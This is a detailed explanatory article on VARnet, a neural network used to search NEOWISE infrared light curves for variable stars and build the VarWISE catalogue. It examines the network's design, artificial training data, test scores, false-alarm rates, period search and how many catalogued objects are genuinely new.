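Putting u and v into the formula gives the exponent −2πi × α_k × n × (N − 1)/N. For 250 measurements, (N − 1)/N is 0.996, so α_k is very nearly a frequency in cycles per measurement. An α of 0.1 corresponds to a pattern that repeats every ten measurements, almost regardless of the length of the light curve or the number of zeros added to it.

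VARnet's 700 frequencies can be too few for the sources with the most data, and training can move them but cannot add more. In a light curve with 250 measurements, a regular signal produces a peak about 1/250 wide, and the initial spacing of 1/700 puts nearly three frequencies across it. With 2,000 measurements, the peak is only about 1/2,000 wide and can fall between two frequencies. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* warns that a search with such coarse spacing can miss the most important peaks entirely.

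### Order instead of time

In the FEFT, n is a measurement's place in the list, so the transform treats the measurements as evenly spaced. In the NEOWISE data, the gap between one measurement and the next can be three hours or six months. A conventional period search instead uses the actual time t of each measurement, with e^(−2πift) in the sum for a frequency f.

The pulsating star with a period of 0.6 days, for example, moves through 0.19 of a cycle between exposures, so within a visit it matches a frequency near α = 0.19. But the first measurement after a six-month gap is a third of a cycle ahead of the previous one in phase, instead of 0.19. A missing exposure also changes the phase difference between consecutive measurements.

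The waves from different visits therefore fall out of step and partly cancel when the FEFT adds them. If the offsets are effectively random, the signal from 20 visits is about √20, or 4.5, times the signal from one. The noise also grows by a factor of 4.5, so at that frequency the star stands out no more clearly in ten years of data than in a single visit. A transform that used the true times and the right period would increase the signal 20 times.

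Slow changes are preserved better. A star with a three-year cycle completes it over about six visits, or 72 measurements at 12 per visit, so it shows up near α = 0.014 if the visits contain similar numbers of measurements.

The network receives the true times only through the third input channel, which scales them from 0 to 1. The 0.6-day star completes 6,667 cycles in that range, and a few convolutional layers could hardly work out its phase from such finely spaced values. VARnet can still flag the star because the spread in its brightness is much larger than the measurement errors. But a frequency in the FEFT does not give a period in days, and Paz and colleagues measured periods in a separate step that used the true times.

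Other networks use the observation times more directly. ALeRCE, a project that classifies changing objects in sky surveys, has a network called ATAT that encodes each observation with sine waves that depend on when the telescope made it. The network in *Data-driven characterisation of variable source light curves with multimodal representation learning* (2026) uses both the light curve and its periodogram, a graph of how strongly each frequency is present. Using both improved accuracy for individual classes by up to 14.9 percentage points over the better of the two alone. VARnet might benefit from a periodogram too, but calculating one for every source would bring back much of the computation that Paz wanted to avoid.

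### From frequencies to probabilities

The FEFT produces 700 values in each of four channels. Three more convolutional layers then slide along the frequencies instead of the measurements. They merge the four channels and combine neighbouring frequencies, which is useful because a signal usually covers more than one frequency. In each of the three fully connected layers that follow, every output depends on every input. The last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each class.

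A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If ν_i is the logit for class i, its probability is

p_i = e^(ν_i) / Σ e^(ν_j), summed over all classes j

In 2024 Paz used four classes: null (no visible change), transient (a single event), pulsator and transit (an eclipsing pair). He also trained a version that merged the last two, which the network often confused. For the full run, Paz and colleagues used three classes: null, transient and continuous variable. If a source has logits of 0.5, −1.0 and 3.0 for these classes, softmax gives 7, 2 and 91 per cent, so VARnet labels the source a continuous variable with 91 per cent confidence.

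This confidence helps rank sources, but it does not mean that 91 per cent of the sources with that score really vary. Softmax only makes the numbers positive and makes them add up to one. The share that do vary also depends on how common variable objects are among the sources searched. If steady sources are more common in the sky than in the training examples, more of the flags at any given confidence will be false.

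## How VARnet was trained and tested

A network like VARnet needs many thousands of labelled examples to set its weights. Paz found only about 40 outbursts that NEOWISE had recorded well enough to use. Known eclipsing binaries and pulsating stars were more plentiful, but still too few to train even a medium-sized network. He therefore wrote a program to make artificial light curves for training, and kept the real ones for testing. The program made new curves on demand, so no curve came up twice and the network could not memorise the answers.

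### Making artificial light curves

Each artificial light curve starts as a formula for a source's true brightness over time. The program calculates the brightness at the times NEOWISE would have observed the source, then adds random noise that follows a bell curve.

The source's normal brightness is a random magnitude between 6 and 16, with faint values more common, as in the sky. Paz set the noise level separately, from 0.0001 to 0.1, because even a bright star can have large errors if the sky behind it glows. He gives no unit, but the numbers only make sense as fractions of the source's brightness (0.01 to 10 per cent), since noise of 0.1 janskys would be about 800 times the flux of a magnitude 16 star. The errors listed in the archive do not exactly match the real scatter, so he also multiplied the noise by a random factor between 0.4 and 0.6, the range that gave the best results.

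The program puts 10 to 50 exposures in each visit, 0.115 days apart, and leaves 170 days between visits. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two intervals, evidently by mistake.) Over 4,000 days, this gives about 23 visits and 230 to 1,150 measurements. Real light curves are less regular, because filters remove some exposures and the telescope misses faint stars in others.

The four classes differ only in the formula for the true brightness:

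| Class | Shape | Settings chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Flat line | None beyond brightness and noise |
| Outburst | Fast rise, slower fade | Start date; duration of 600 to 3,000 days; sharpness; speed of fading |
| Eclipse | Two trapezoid-shaped dips per orbit | Period of 0.1 to 25 days; depth; length of the dips |
| Pulsation | Smooth repeating wave | Period of 0.1 to 500 days; number, position and height of peaks |

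In a trapezoid-shaped dip, the brightness falls at a constant rate, stays level while one star covers part of the other, and then rises at a constant rate. The main dip is at least three times as deep as the noise and removes at most 60 per cent of the light, or 75 per cent according to the pseudocode. The other dip, half an orbit later, is between 0.2 and 0.9 times as deep as the main one.

For outbursts, Paz chose a formula because its curve looked right, without modelling the physics. The extra light, as a multiple of the normal brightness, is

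1/(x s √(2π)) × exp(−(arsech x − u)² / (2s²))

where x is the fraction of the event that has passed, s is between 1 and 2 and sets the sharpness, and u is between 1 and 3 and sets the speed of fading. The function arsech falls from infinity at x = 0 to zero at x = 1. With these settings, the source peaks between 0.2 and 28 per cent of the way through the event, at roughly 2 to 16 times its normal brightness. The printed formula divides by the time in days instead of by x. That would limit the brightening to about 2.5 per cent, so it is probably another slip.

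In half of the outbursts, the program deletes every measurement less than 25 per cent above normal to imitate a star that the telescope can detect only while it is erupting. Every artificial event spans at least three visits, but VARnet also flagged a real supernova that was bright during only one visit.

To make a pulsation, the program divides one cycle into 100 steps and places one to five spikes at random steps. It then blurs the spikes with a bell curve and repeats the resulting wave for the whole mission. For example, three spikes of decreasing height at steps 30, 45 and 60 can merge into a hump with a steep rise and a slow decline, much like the light curve of an RR Lyrae star. Blurring also lowers the peaks, by an amount that depends on the bell curve's width. Paz does not give this width, so readers cannot tell from the paper how weak the pulsations in the training data were.

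### The 231 real sources

Training ran for 53 rounds of 20,000 new light curves each, or 1.06 million in total. Paz then tested the network on 231 real NEOWISE sources that Kirkpatrick helped him collect.

The General Catalogue of Variable Stars supplied 48 eclipsing binaries and 49 pulsating stars, including Cepheids, RR Lyrae stars and the slowly pulsating red giants called Miras. The 34 outbursts came from Koji Mukai's list of novae in the Milky Way, and all erupted after the telescope was reactivated in December 2013. The remaining 100 sources came from random places across the sky. Visual inspection confirmed that every variable's change was visible in its W1 light curve and that the 100 random sources looked constant.

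The test therefore consists of clear cases. It contains no active galactic nuclei and no class of young stars, both of which can vary irregularly for years. The artificial variables do not vary irregularly either, since each one flares once or repeats exactly. VarWISE relies on VARnet to find both kinds of object, but the test does not measure how many of them VARnet misses.

Paz calls the 231 sources a validation set, which usually means data used to guide choices during training, and he does not describe a separate set for final testing. He compared wavelets, noise factors and training settings by performance and reported the version with the highest F1 score. If he made those choices using the same 231 sources, the scores are probably somewhat too high.

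### Scores and mistakes

The scores below are averages over the classes, so the 100 constant sources do not dominate them. The last column follows from the accuracy Paz reports.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Correct out of 231 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 213 |
| Variable or constant, same network | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 225 |
| Three classes, retrained network | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 225 |

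The network put 18 sources in the wrong one of the four classes. For 12 of these, it recognised that the source varied but chose the wrong kind of variation, most often confusing pulsators with eclipsing binaries. The stars of a W Ursae Majoris binary orbit so close together that their combined brightness varies smoothly and continuously, much like that of a short-period pulsator. These binaries and pulsators are hard to tell apart without folding the light curve.

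For the three-class version, Paz merged pulsators and eclipsing binaries into one class in both the artificial data and the test set. This helped because confusing the two had been VARnet's most common mistake and no longer counted as an error. A slower method could separate them later.

The four-class network's other six mistakes matter more for a search. The published averages are only possible if it labelled four variables as constant and two constant sources as variable. The three-class network's averages imply that it identified all 34 outbursts and labelled nothing else as an outburst.

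### Speed

VARnet processed a batch of 4,096 light curves in 216 milliseconds, or about 52 microseconds each, on a graphics card at Caltech. In the Orion trial, grouping the detections took 287 seconds and classifying the sources took another 112. The network's calculations took 0.41 of those 112 seconds, and loading data and moving it on and off the graphics card took the rest.

Paz scaled up the 0.41 seconds by the number of rows and estimated that the whole archive would take 1,232 seconds, or 20.5 minutes. But at 52 microseconds per source, the 456 million sources that the team later found would take 6.6 hours, about 19 times as long.

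Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the light curves. The 52-microsecond figure is for light curves with about 2,000 measurements, while sources in the full survey have 216 on average. If processing time is proportional to length, the whole archive would take about 43 minutes. The actual time depends on how the software groups the light curves, because padding makes every curve in a batch as long as the longest one.

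Even 6.6 hours is short compared with the 91 hours of grouping. Paz pointed out that loading the data takes longer. At the rate of the Orion trial, the whole classification step would take about 94 hours on his computer.

### False outbursts and rare variables

When Paz ran the software on real patches of sky, it flagged an unusual number of outbursts. He attributed them to occasional artefacts that had survived the archive's processing, and planned to remove more of them using the quality information in each row of the table.

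The training data partly explain the problem, because every artificial constant source has clean, bell-shaped noise. The network therefore had no examples of a constant star with a few measurements spoiled by a glint or an afterimage. Such a star may look more like an artificial outburst than an artificial constant source. The test was unlikely to reveal this, because a constant star with a badly spoiled light curve would probably have failed the inspection by eye.

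Pagés Navarrete (2026) measured a similar problem directly in *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS*. TESS is a NASA satellite that looks for small dips in starlight caused by passing planets. He trained a small network on artificial trapezoid-shaped dips with noise that followed a bell curve, then checked how often it ranked a real planet above a signal with another cause. It did so 97 per cent of the time when the other signals were eclipsing binaries from a catalogue, but only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when they were false alarms that earlier planet searches had wrongly flagged. Further training on real false alarms raised the second figure to about 80 per cent.

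*Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series* (2025) likewise found that models trained on simulated light curves need further training on real ones to work well. VARnet had no such training. It was scored on real sources, but its test resembles the one with catalogued binaries, and it had no equivalent of the harder test.

The test also had a higher share of variables than the sky does. Variables make up 57 per cent of its 231 sources. By comparison, Pashchenko, Sokolovsky and Gavras (2017), in *Machine learning search for variable stars*, trained their software on 30,265 light curves from one field in a neighbouring galaxy, and only 168 of those came from variables. If VARnet made mistakes on those light curves at the same rate as in its own test, it would flag about 163 of the variables and 600 constant stars, so only about one flag in five would be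 right.

Even that false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it is based on two mistakes in 100 constant sources. The true rate for such sources could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Across 456 million light curves, that would mean between about one million and 32 million false flags.

Pashchenko and colleagues tested their own network under more realistic conditions by running it on all 31,798 light curves from an adjacent field, without first choosing clear cases. Of the 205 sources it selected, 178 were real variables.

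### No comparison with a simpler method

Paz argues that a neural network suits the problem because it can look for faint signals without folding and can process thousands of light curves at once. He also expected it to pick up small variations that "more blunt traditional methods" might discard, and to filter out false ones before any slower analysis. The speed measurements support his claim about processing, but the test cannot show whether VARnet is better at finding small variations, because a person looking at the data could see the variation in every variable object tested.

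Showing what the network adds would also require running a simpler method on the same light curves. In *Comparative performance of selected variability detection techniques in photometric time series*, Sokolovsky, Gavras and colleagues (2016) compared 18 simple statistics on 127,539 objects, of which 1,251 were variable. They recommended using the interquartile range together with a statistic called 1/η. The interquartile range is larger for a variable than for a constant star of similar brightness. The statistic 1/η is the variance of the measurements divided by the average squared difference between each measurement and the next. This ratio is about 0.5 for pure noise and higher when the brightness drifts slowly, because successive measurements are then alike.

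A program can calculate both statistics in a single pass through a light curve, and a cut-off on either one would catch many strongly variable objects. But brief eclipses hardly change the interquartile range, so a network may well do better on eclipsing binaries.

Evidence from other studies is mixed on how much a neural network helps. On the light curves that Pashchenko and colleagues used for training, the best single statistic had an F1 score of 0.59, while a small neural network that combined 18 statistics reached 0.81. VARnet, by contrast, works directly from the measurements.

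Baymakanov, Khamitov and colleagues (2026) compared those two approaches on about 41,000 known variable stars of seven types in *Feature-Based and Deep Learning Methods for Astronomical Light Curve Classification*. A decision-tree method using statistics identified the type correctly 90.7 per cent of the time, while the best network using the measurements was correct 76.3 per cent of the time. *StarEmbed* (2025) reports a much smaller gap in earlier work, where networks came within 1 to 3 per cent of the accuracy of methods using hand-picked statistics.

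These results do not apply directly to VARnet, because sorting known variables by type is a different task from finding them. Baymakanov and colleagues also think a shortage of labelled examples limited their networks, a problem Paz avoided with artificial data. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a network beats a simple cut-off. In *A Catalogue of Mid-infrared Variable Sources from unTimely*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched NEOWISE data with standard statistics, but they used stacked exposures, so their results cannot serve as the comparison either.

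Neither VARnet paper reports such a comparison, so the network's own contribution remains unmeasured. In the full survey, Paz and colleagues applied statistical cut-offs only to sources that VARnet had already flagged, and they do not report how many of the same variables the cut-offs would have found alone.

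## From 40 million flags to a catalogue sorted by type

Paz and colleagues ran the three-class version of VARnet on all 456 million light curves. It flagged 40 million of them, about one in eleven, as outbursts or continuous variables. Later steps discarded about 95 per cent of the flags, leaving 1.9 million objects in the finished catalogue.

### Why a good test score allowed millions of false flags

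The share of flags that are right depends on how common variables are. Suppose that a share p of all sources vary, and that the network flags a share r of the variable sources and a share f of the steady ones. The precision is then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The three-class network's published scores are only possible if it wrongly flagged between two and five of the 100 constant sources in its test. With three false flags and three missed variables, f is 3 per cent and r is about 98 per cent. The table applies these rates to the test and then to the whole survey, with three guesses at how many sources vary:

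| Sources | Share that vary | Variable sources flagged | Steady sources flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 in the test | 57% | 128 | 3 | 98% |
| 456 million | 3.3% | 14.8 million | 13.2 million | 53% |
| 456 million | 1% | 4.5 million | 13.5 million | 25% |
| 456 million | 0.4% | 1.8 million | 13.6 million | 12% |

The lowest guess is roughly the share of sources that ended up in VarWISE. The highest comes from *Near-Infrared Variability in the 2MASS Calibration Fields* (Plavchan, Jura and colleagues, 2007), which reports 247 variables among 7,554 sources. The team chose those sources mainly for their red colour and had hundreds or thousands of measurements of each, so the share in NEOWISE could be quite different. The team also found more false variables than real ones before cleaning up its list, mostly because of atmospheric blurring, which does not affect a space telescope.

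VARnet flagged 40 million sources, more than any row of the table predicts. Even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the highest that fits the test scores, would give only 23 million false flags. If the two million or so flags that survived the next step were the only real ones, the rate would have been about 8 per cent. It was probably lower, since that step also removed real variables with weak signals. When the team inspected the flagged sources, they found real variables among the high-confidence flags, but many of the lower-confidence ones were false or barely rose above the noise.

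### Cuts on the size of the variation

Paz and colleagues set a minimum confidence, which they do not state, and added two statistical cuts. They chose the limits by checking them against a set of known variables:

continuous variables: IQR(J) > (3 + 2λ) × σ, with more than 120 measurements

outbursts: max(J) > (5 + 5λ) × σ, with more than 20 measurements

Here J is the set of W1 fluxes in the light curve, IQR is the interquartile range and σ is the mean error of the fluxes. λ makes the cuts stricter near the plane of the Milky Way, where the team saw many more false flags. Crowding there makes the brightness of sources harder to measure. Within 10 degrees of the plane, λ is 1 − |b|/10, where b is the Galactic latitude, or angle from the plane, in degrees. Beyond that, λ is zero.

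| Distance from the plane | λ | Minimum IQR for continuous variables | Minimum peak for outbursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees or more | 0 | 3σ | 5σ |
| 4 degrees | 0.6 | 4.2σ | 8σ |
| 0 degrees | 1 | 5σ | 10σ |

A pulsating star 4 degrees from the Galactic plane, with a mean error of 0.10 millijanskys (mJy) and an interquartile range of 0.38 mJy, would fail because its range must exceed 0.42 mJy. A nova with the same error that peaks 0.70 mJy above its usual level would also fail, because the limit for that rise is 0.80 mJy. At 15 degrees the limits are 0.30 and 0.50 mJy, so both objects would pass. The stricter limits near the plane therefore add to the loss of variables that crowding already causes there.

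Random noise alone would almost never make a steady star pass the cut for continuous variables. With 120 measurements and bell-shaped noise that matches its listed errors, such a star would have an interquartile range of about 1.35σ, give or take 0.14σ. Most of the remaining false variables are sources whose measurements scatter by more than their listed errors, such as merged images of two stars or stars beside glowing gas. A star that varies as a sine wave passes if its brightness swings by more than about 2.3σ either side of the mean, or 3.8σ in the plane itself.

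The same cut, as printed in the paper, would remove many eclipsing binaries. Eclipses that take up less than about a quarter of the orbit can hardly raise the interquartile range above 3σ, however deep they are. The binary used earlier to illustrate VARnet's input loses 37 per cent of its light in eclipse, but its interquartile range is only 0.18 mJy, or 1.6 times its error of about 0.11 mJy, so it would fail the cut even far from the plane. But the catalogue contains many binaries with flat light curves between eclipses. Either these have unusually long eclipses, or the team's software applied a different rule from the one in the paper.

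The paper defines J in its cut for outbursts as plain flux, but the cut makes sense only if J is the flux above the source's usual level. Otherwise, a steady star with errors of 3 per cent would pass anywhere in the sky, because its flux is 33 times its error. The cut also requires at least 21 measurements, which excludes most novae that NEOWISE could see during only one visit, since few visits have that many exposures.

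These cuts left 2,028,986 candidates, of which 73,490 were outbursts and 1,955,496 were continuous variables. The team then removed 110,904 sources bright enough to saturate the detector, leaving 1,918,082 objects in the Extended Catalog, about one in 240 of the sources VARnet had examined.

### How the period search works

With so few sources left, the team could phase-fold the continuous variables. Folding these two million would take about 2,600 core-hours, or between eight and nine hours on the 308 cores used for grouping, under the same rough assumptions that gave 600,000 core-hours for all 456 million sources.

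They used a version of a method that Plavchan and colleagues had developed for their 2MASS search. Kirkpatrick and Roc Cutri, who both worked on VarWISE, were among the authors of that earlier paper. For each trial period p, the software folds the light curve and calculates a smoothed copy of it. The smoothed value S at each point is the average of all fluxes within 5 per cent of a cycle on either side. The software then adds up the squared differences between the measured fluxes F and the smoothed ones:

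E(p) = Σ (F_i − S_i)²

At the right period, neighbouring points in the folded plot have similar brightness, so the smoothed curve follows them closely and E is small. At a wrong period, bright and faint measurements end up side by side, so E is larger. For example, if a star has 250 measurements and its brightness follows a sine wave that reaches three times the measurement error above and below the mean, E is about 1,320 times the squared error at a typical wrong period and about 240 times at the right one.

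The software converts E(p) into a significance, which is the number of standard deviations by which E(p) lies below its average over all trial periods. It keeps the best period and, as an alternative, the best of those more than 12.5 per cent away from it.

The method assumes no particular light-curve shape, so it can find both narrow eclipses and smooth pulsations. The NASA Exoplanet Archive compares it to phase dispersion minimization, an older method that divides the folded curve into bins and measures the scatter in each. Plavchan and colleagues avoided bins because an eclipse can straddle two of them. They smoothed over 6 per cent of a cycle and scored only the 25 worst-fitting points, then inspected about 35,000 folded light curves by eye. Paz and colleagues scored every point and smoothed over 10 per cent of a cycle, a width they considered a good compromise between sharp eclipses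 and smooth waves.

### Gaps between the trial periods

The 441,300 trial periods run from 0.1 to 999 days. They are closest together at short periods. Over T days, changing a period p by a small step shifts the end of the folded light curve by about T × step / p² cycles. The last column gives this shift for ten years of data, at the shortest period in each range:

| Periods (days) | Step (days) | Number of trials | Shift per step (cycles) |
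|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 5 | 0.000025 | 196,000 | 9.1 |
| 5 to 15 | 0.00005 | 200,000 | 0.007 |
| 15 to 30 | 0.0005 | 30,000 | 0.008 |
| 30 to 100 | 0.005 | 14,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 to 500 | 0.5 | 800 | 0.18 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.01 |

Plavchan and colleagues used steps that shift the light curve by half a cycle, and missed periods when the steps were larger. By that standard, the VarWISE steps are too large for periods below about 0.43 days. A pulsating star with a period of 0.6 days is safe, because the nearest trial period is at most half a step away and shifts the last measurements by no more than 0.13 cycles. For a star with a period of 0.3 days, the shift can reach half a cycle, which smears out the folded curve.

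Many W Ursae Majoris binaries and some RR Lyrae stars have periods in this range. The search tests only about 13,000 periods between 0.1 and 0.43 days, whereas half-cycle steps would require about 56,000. More than half of the periods it tests are five days or longer, where the steps are finer than necessary.

### Why the best period is often half or twice the true one

A star whose brightness repeats every 0.6 days also repeats every 1.2 days. Folding its measurements at 1.2 days still gives a smooth curve, with two copies of the same wave side by side, so a search can mistake 1.2 days for the true period. The wider spacing of trials at short periods may make such errors more common. Near twice the true period, an error of half a step shifts the measurements by only half as much of the star's real cycle, so the longer period can give a cleaner fold.

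Period searches often give half the true period for eclipsing binaries. If the two stars are alike, the two eclipses in each orbit look the same, and folding the brightness measurements at half the orbital period places one eclipse on top of the other. Brightness measurements alone may not be enough to determine which period is right. Plavchan and colleagues found a faint red star whose eclipses fitted two explanations. Either two similar small stars orbit each other every 1.7644 days, or one star has an unseen companion, possibly the size of Jupiter, that passes in front of it every 0.8822 days. They needed to measure the star's motion towards and away from Earth to tell which explanation was right.

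When they tested the method on 200 artificial eclipsing systems, they counted a result as correct if it was the true period or a simple multiple or fraction of it, from one fifth to three times its length. *A comparison of period finding algorithms* (Graham, Drake and colleagues, 2013) tested other popular methods on variable stars from three surveys and found that multiples and fractions of the true period were a significant problem for them too. The methods that measure scatter in the folded curve gave the best results overall.

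VarWISE lists two periods for each periodic object, and the second is often the correct one. But among 110 W Ursae Majoris candidates that the team later inspected, 30 had a true period of one half or two thirds of a listed one. The second period also cannot correct the small errors caused by the six-month gaps between visits. For the 0.6-day star, the likely errors are 0.598 and 0.602 days, which the software ignores because they are within 12.5 per cent of the best period.

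The gaps can also make an object seem periodic when it isn't. Suppose visits are 182 days apart and the trial period is 192 days. Each visit then falls about 5 per cent of a cycle before the previous one, so 20 visits cover the folded plot once, and any slow change over the ten years looks like one smooth cycle. Paz and colleagues warn that some objects labelled as Cepheids have periods suspiciously close to six months or a year. The catalogue has a column marking periods that are likely to be errors of this kind.

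### The nine types

Paz and colleagues sorted the candidates into nine broad types. They avoided finer divisions, which would have made some labels less reliable or required information, such as measured distances, that is unavailable for many infrared sources.

| Label | Type | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| cep | Cepheids and similar pulsating stars | Sawtooth, mostly with longer periods |
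| rr | RR Lyrae stars | Sawtooth with a short period |
| lpv | Long-period variables, such as Miras | Large, slow changes, often in red stars |
| ea | Algol-type eclipsing binaries | Flat between eclipses, period usually over a day |
| ew | W Ursae Majoris-type eclipsing binaries | Continuous change, period usually under two days |
| yso | Young stellar objects | Large changes, often in red sources |
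| agn | Active galactic nuclei | Irregular changes |
| cv | Cataclysmic variables | Outburst without a known galaxy at the same position |
| sn | Supernovae | Outburst at the position of a known galaxy |

The last two labels depend only on whether an outburst coincides with a known galaxy. The team labelled an outburst a supernova if it lay within 2 arcseconds of an object in the Gaia satellite's lists of galaxies and quasars. WISE can see few individual stars beyond the Local Group (the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours), so an outburst in a more distant galaxy is likely to be something as luminous as a supernova. The team labelled all other outbursts cataclysmic variables, a label that here covers both novae and eruptions of young stars.

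This rule can miss supernovae and can mislabel other objects as supernovae. It will mislabel a supernova behind the plane of the Milky Way, because the galaxy lists leave out that region. It will also mislabel a supernova in a galaxy that Gaia did not list, or one several arcseconds from its galaxy's centre. An active galactic nucleus can brighten enough to look like an outburst, and the rule then labels it a supernova. Most of the supernova candidates that the team later inspected looked like active galactic nuclei.

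The team did not use the Gaia lists to label active galactic nuclei among the continuous variables, because they hoped to find new ones. They also left out a type for rotating stars with dark spots, whose brightness may hardly change in the infrared. Some stars that gravity has stretched out of shape vary smoothly as they rotate, and these probably ended up among the W Ursae Majoris binaries.

### Sorting with decision trees

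For the other seven types, Paz and colleagues used XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning program that builds a series of decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about an object, such as whether its period is longer than half a day, and the answers determine a score. XGBoost trains one tree, calculates how far its answers are from the correct ones, and trains the next tree to predict those errors. It adds the trees' scores together and repeats the process many times.

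A made-up example with just two types, RR Lyrae stars and W Ursae Majoris binaries, shows how the scores add up. A total score s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the object is an RR Lyrae star:

| Step | Score added | Total score | Probability of RR Lyrae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Tree 1: period above 0.45 days | 0.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Tree 2: brightness rises faster than it falls | 0.9 | 1.7 | 85% |
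| Tree 3: colour typical of RR Lyrae stars | 0.6 | 2.3 | 91% |

The team chose decision trees because they can combine different kinds of information and cope well when some types of object have far fewer examples than others. The choice fits the comparison by Baymakanov and colleagues, in which decision trees beat neural networks.

XGBoost received 32 numbers for each object. Four were the two best periods and the significance of each. Six were colours, the differences in magnitude between W1 and other infrared bands, which help identify dusty young stars and active galactic nuclei. Most of the rest described how the brightness measurements were spread, including the interquartile range and the 1/η statistic that Sokolovsky and colleagues recommended.

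Six more described the shape of the folded light curve. To get these, the team fitted a sum of four sine waves:

brightness at phase x = a₀ + Σ a_k sin(2πkx + φ_k), summed over k from 1 to 4

For a simple sine wave, only a₁ is above zero. An ideal sawtooth also contains the faster waves, with a₂/a₁ = 0.5 and a₄/a₁ = 0.25, so these ratios measure how sharp the variation is. The difference φ₂ − 2φ₁ helps show whether the brightness rises or falls more steeply. It does not depend on where the cycle starts, because moving the starting point changes φ₂ by twice as much as φ₁. But these numbers depend on the period used. When plotted at half its true period, a W Ursae Majoris binary shows one dip per cycle instead of two and looks more like a pulsating star.

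The team left out distances and visible-light spectra, which would help identify many stars but are often missing for objects behind thick dust. A program trained to rely on them could do badly on the objects that only an infrared survey can find.

### Training examples from visible light

The training set contained 910,697 variable objects from earlier catalogues. Most came from Gaia and the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California. Both observe mainly in visible light. A smaller catalogue from 2018 had used NEOWISE data. The team matched objects whose positions agreed to within 2 arcseconds and removed poor examples, such as a known variable that happened to lie close to one of their own false detections.

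They tested XGBoost on another 113,840 objects from the same catalogues. Its F1 score averaged 0.95 across the seven types, meaning it reproduced most of the catalogues' labels. Software had also assigned many of those labels, so the score partly measures agreement between programs.

The test also contained only objects that earlier surveys had listed as variable. XGBoost has no category for steady sources, so a false candidate that reaches this stage will usually receive one of the seven labels. If the label's confidence is below 0.4, the catalogue lists the object as "unclear". IRSA's *VarWISE Catalog Definitions* recommends using labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, but this measures confidence in the type of variable, not in whether the object varies.

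Paz and colleagues say they matched the earlier catalogues to their list of NEOWISE variables, but not at which stage. The training and test objects total 1,024,537, more than half the size of the Extended Catalog. If they all came from the final list, earlier surveys had already found more than half of the objects in it. They may instead have come from the 40 million flags, in which case the statistical cuts could have removed many of them.

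The paper warns that a high score on these examples does not guarantee good results for objects unlike them, especially rare events and phenomena that are hard to see in visible light. It describes automatic sorting as "only as reliable as the data on which it was trained". A young star deep in dust, for example, may be missing from Gaia's catalogue, so XGBoost had to classify it using examples of less hidden young stars.

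Astronomers working with WISE data had recognised this problem more than a decade earlier. *Automated Classification of Periodic Variable Stars* (2014) describes a similar program that also learned from variables known from visible-light surveys. The team planned to compensate for the bias with active learning, in which people label selected new objects, often those the program classifies with the least confidence, and add them to the training set. Paz and colleagues do not report doing this.

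## How many of the objects are new and how many are real

The figure of 1.5 million comes from a subtraction. Paz and colleagues looked up their candidates in SIMBAD, a database of astronomical objects, and found that it already listed 344,720 of the 1,918,082 in the Extended Catalog as variable. They count the other 1.57 million as new. They made the same check for the Pure Catalog, the 457,080 candidates that pass stricter quality cuts. The last row of the table follows from the other two:

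| Set of candidates | Total | Known from SIMBAD | New | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Catalog | 1,918,082 | 344,720 | 1,573,362 | 82% |
| Pure Catalog | 457,080 | 229,365 | 227,715 | 50% |
| Extended Catalog without the Pure Catalog | 1,461,002 | 115,355 | 1,345,647 | 92% |

More than 85 per cent of the new objects are therefore outside the high-confidence set. The Society for Science prize profile and the news reports gave only the larger total.

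### What the Pure Catalog requires

Every object in the Pure Catalog meets these conditions:

| Applies to | Condition |
|---|---|
| All types | Probably not a blend of several sources |
| All types | Probably not affected by an afterimage |
| All types | Variation more than 5 times the typical error |
| All types | Confidence in the type above 0.8, or variation more than 10 times the typical error |
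| Eclipsing binaries, RR Lyrae stars, Cepheids | Significance of the best period above 12.5 |
| Long-period variables | Variation more than 7 times the typical error |

Variation here is the span between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a source's flux measurements, and the typical error is the median of their listed errors. For a steady star with normally distributed noise that matches its listed errors, the ratio of variation to typical error would be about 3.3.

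The minimum score of 5 probably removed few continuous variables, because a star that varies as a sine wave and only just passes the earlier cut on the interquartile range would score about 6. The conditions on confidence, periods and blending probably removed more objects, although Paz and colleagues do not report how many each one removed. RR Lyrae is the second most common label in the Extended Catalog but is not among the top four in the Pure Catalog, which suggests that many of the light curves with that label did not fold well or were not classified confidently.

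Long-period variables are exempt from the period condition because the telescope's timing makes many of them difficult or impossible to fold.

A real variable can easily fail these tests. For instance, if a pulsating star has a period of 0.3 days, that period may fall between two trial periods, and the best trial period will then have a low significance even if the star's brightness clearly changes.

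### What "new" means

The CDS, an astronomical data centre in Strasbourg, runs SIMBAD, a database of objects that astronomers have studied in scientific articles. SIMBAD assigns each object a type, and Paz and colleagues accepted 62 of these types as confirmation that a source varies. A candidate counts as new if SIMBAD has no entry for it or lists it under any other type, such as an ordinary star.

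The claim is that these objects vary in brightness, not that they were previously undetected. Most of the new objects are probably already listed in AllWISE as points of light, because the team took the candidates' colours from that catalogue. The phrase "unknown objects" in the news reports is misleading, since a star can be in several sky catalogues without anyone having noticed that its brightness changes.

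Some of the 62 accepted types do not require an object to vary. They include quasars, carbon stars, planets and spectroscopic binaries, which are pairs of stars that astronomers recognise from shifts in their spectra. A quasar identified from its spectrum would count as known even if nobody had ever seen it vary. This lowers the count of new variables somewhat, but variables missing from SIMBAD raise it, probably by much more.

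### Published variables that SIMBAD leaves out

Loup, Oberto and colleagues, who work on the SIMBAD database, write in *What Is SIMBAD, and What Is It Not?* that it "is not a catalogue, and should not be used as a catalogue". They explain that it usually leaves out long lists of survey sources that nobody has characterised. The CDS keeps those lists in a second database, VizieR, and recommends using the two together.

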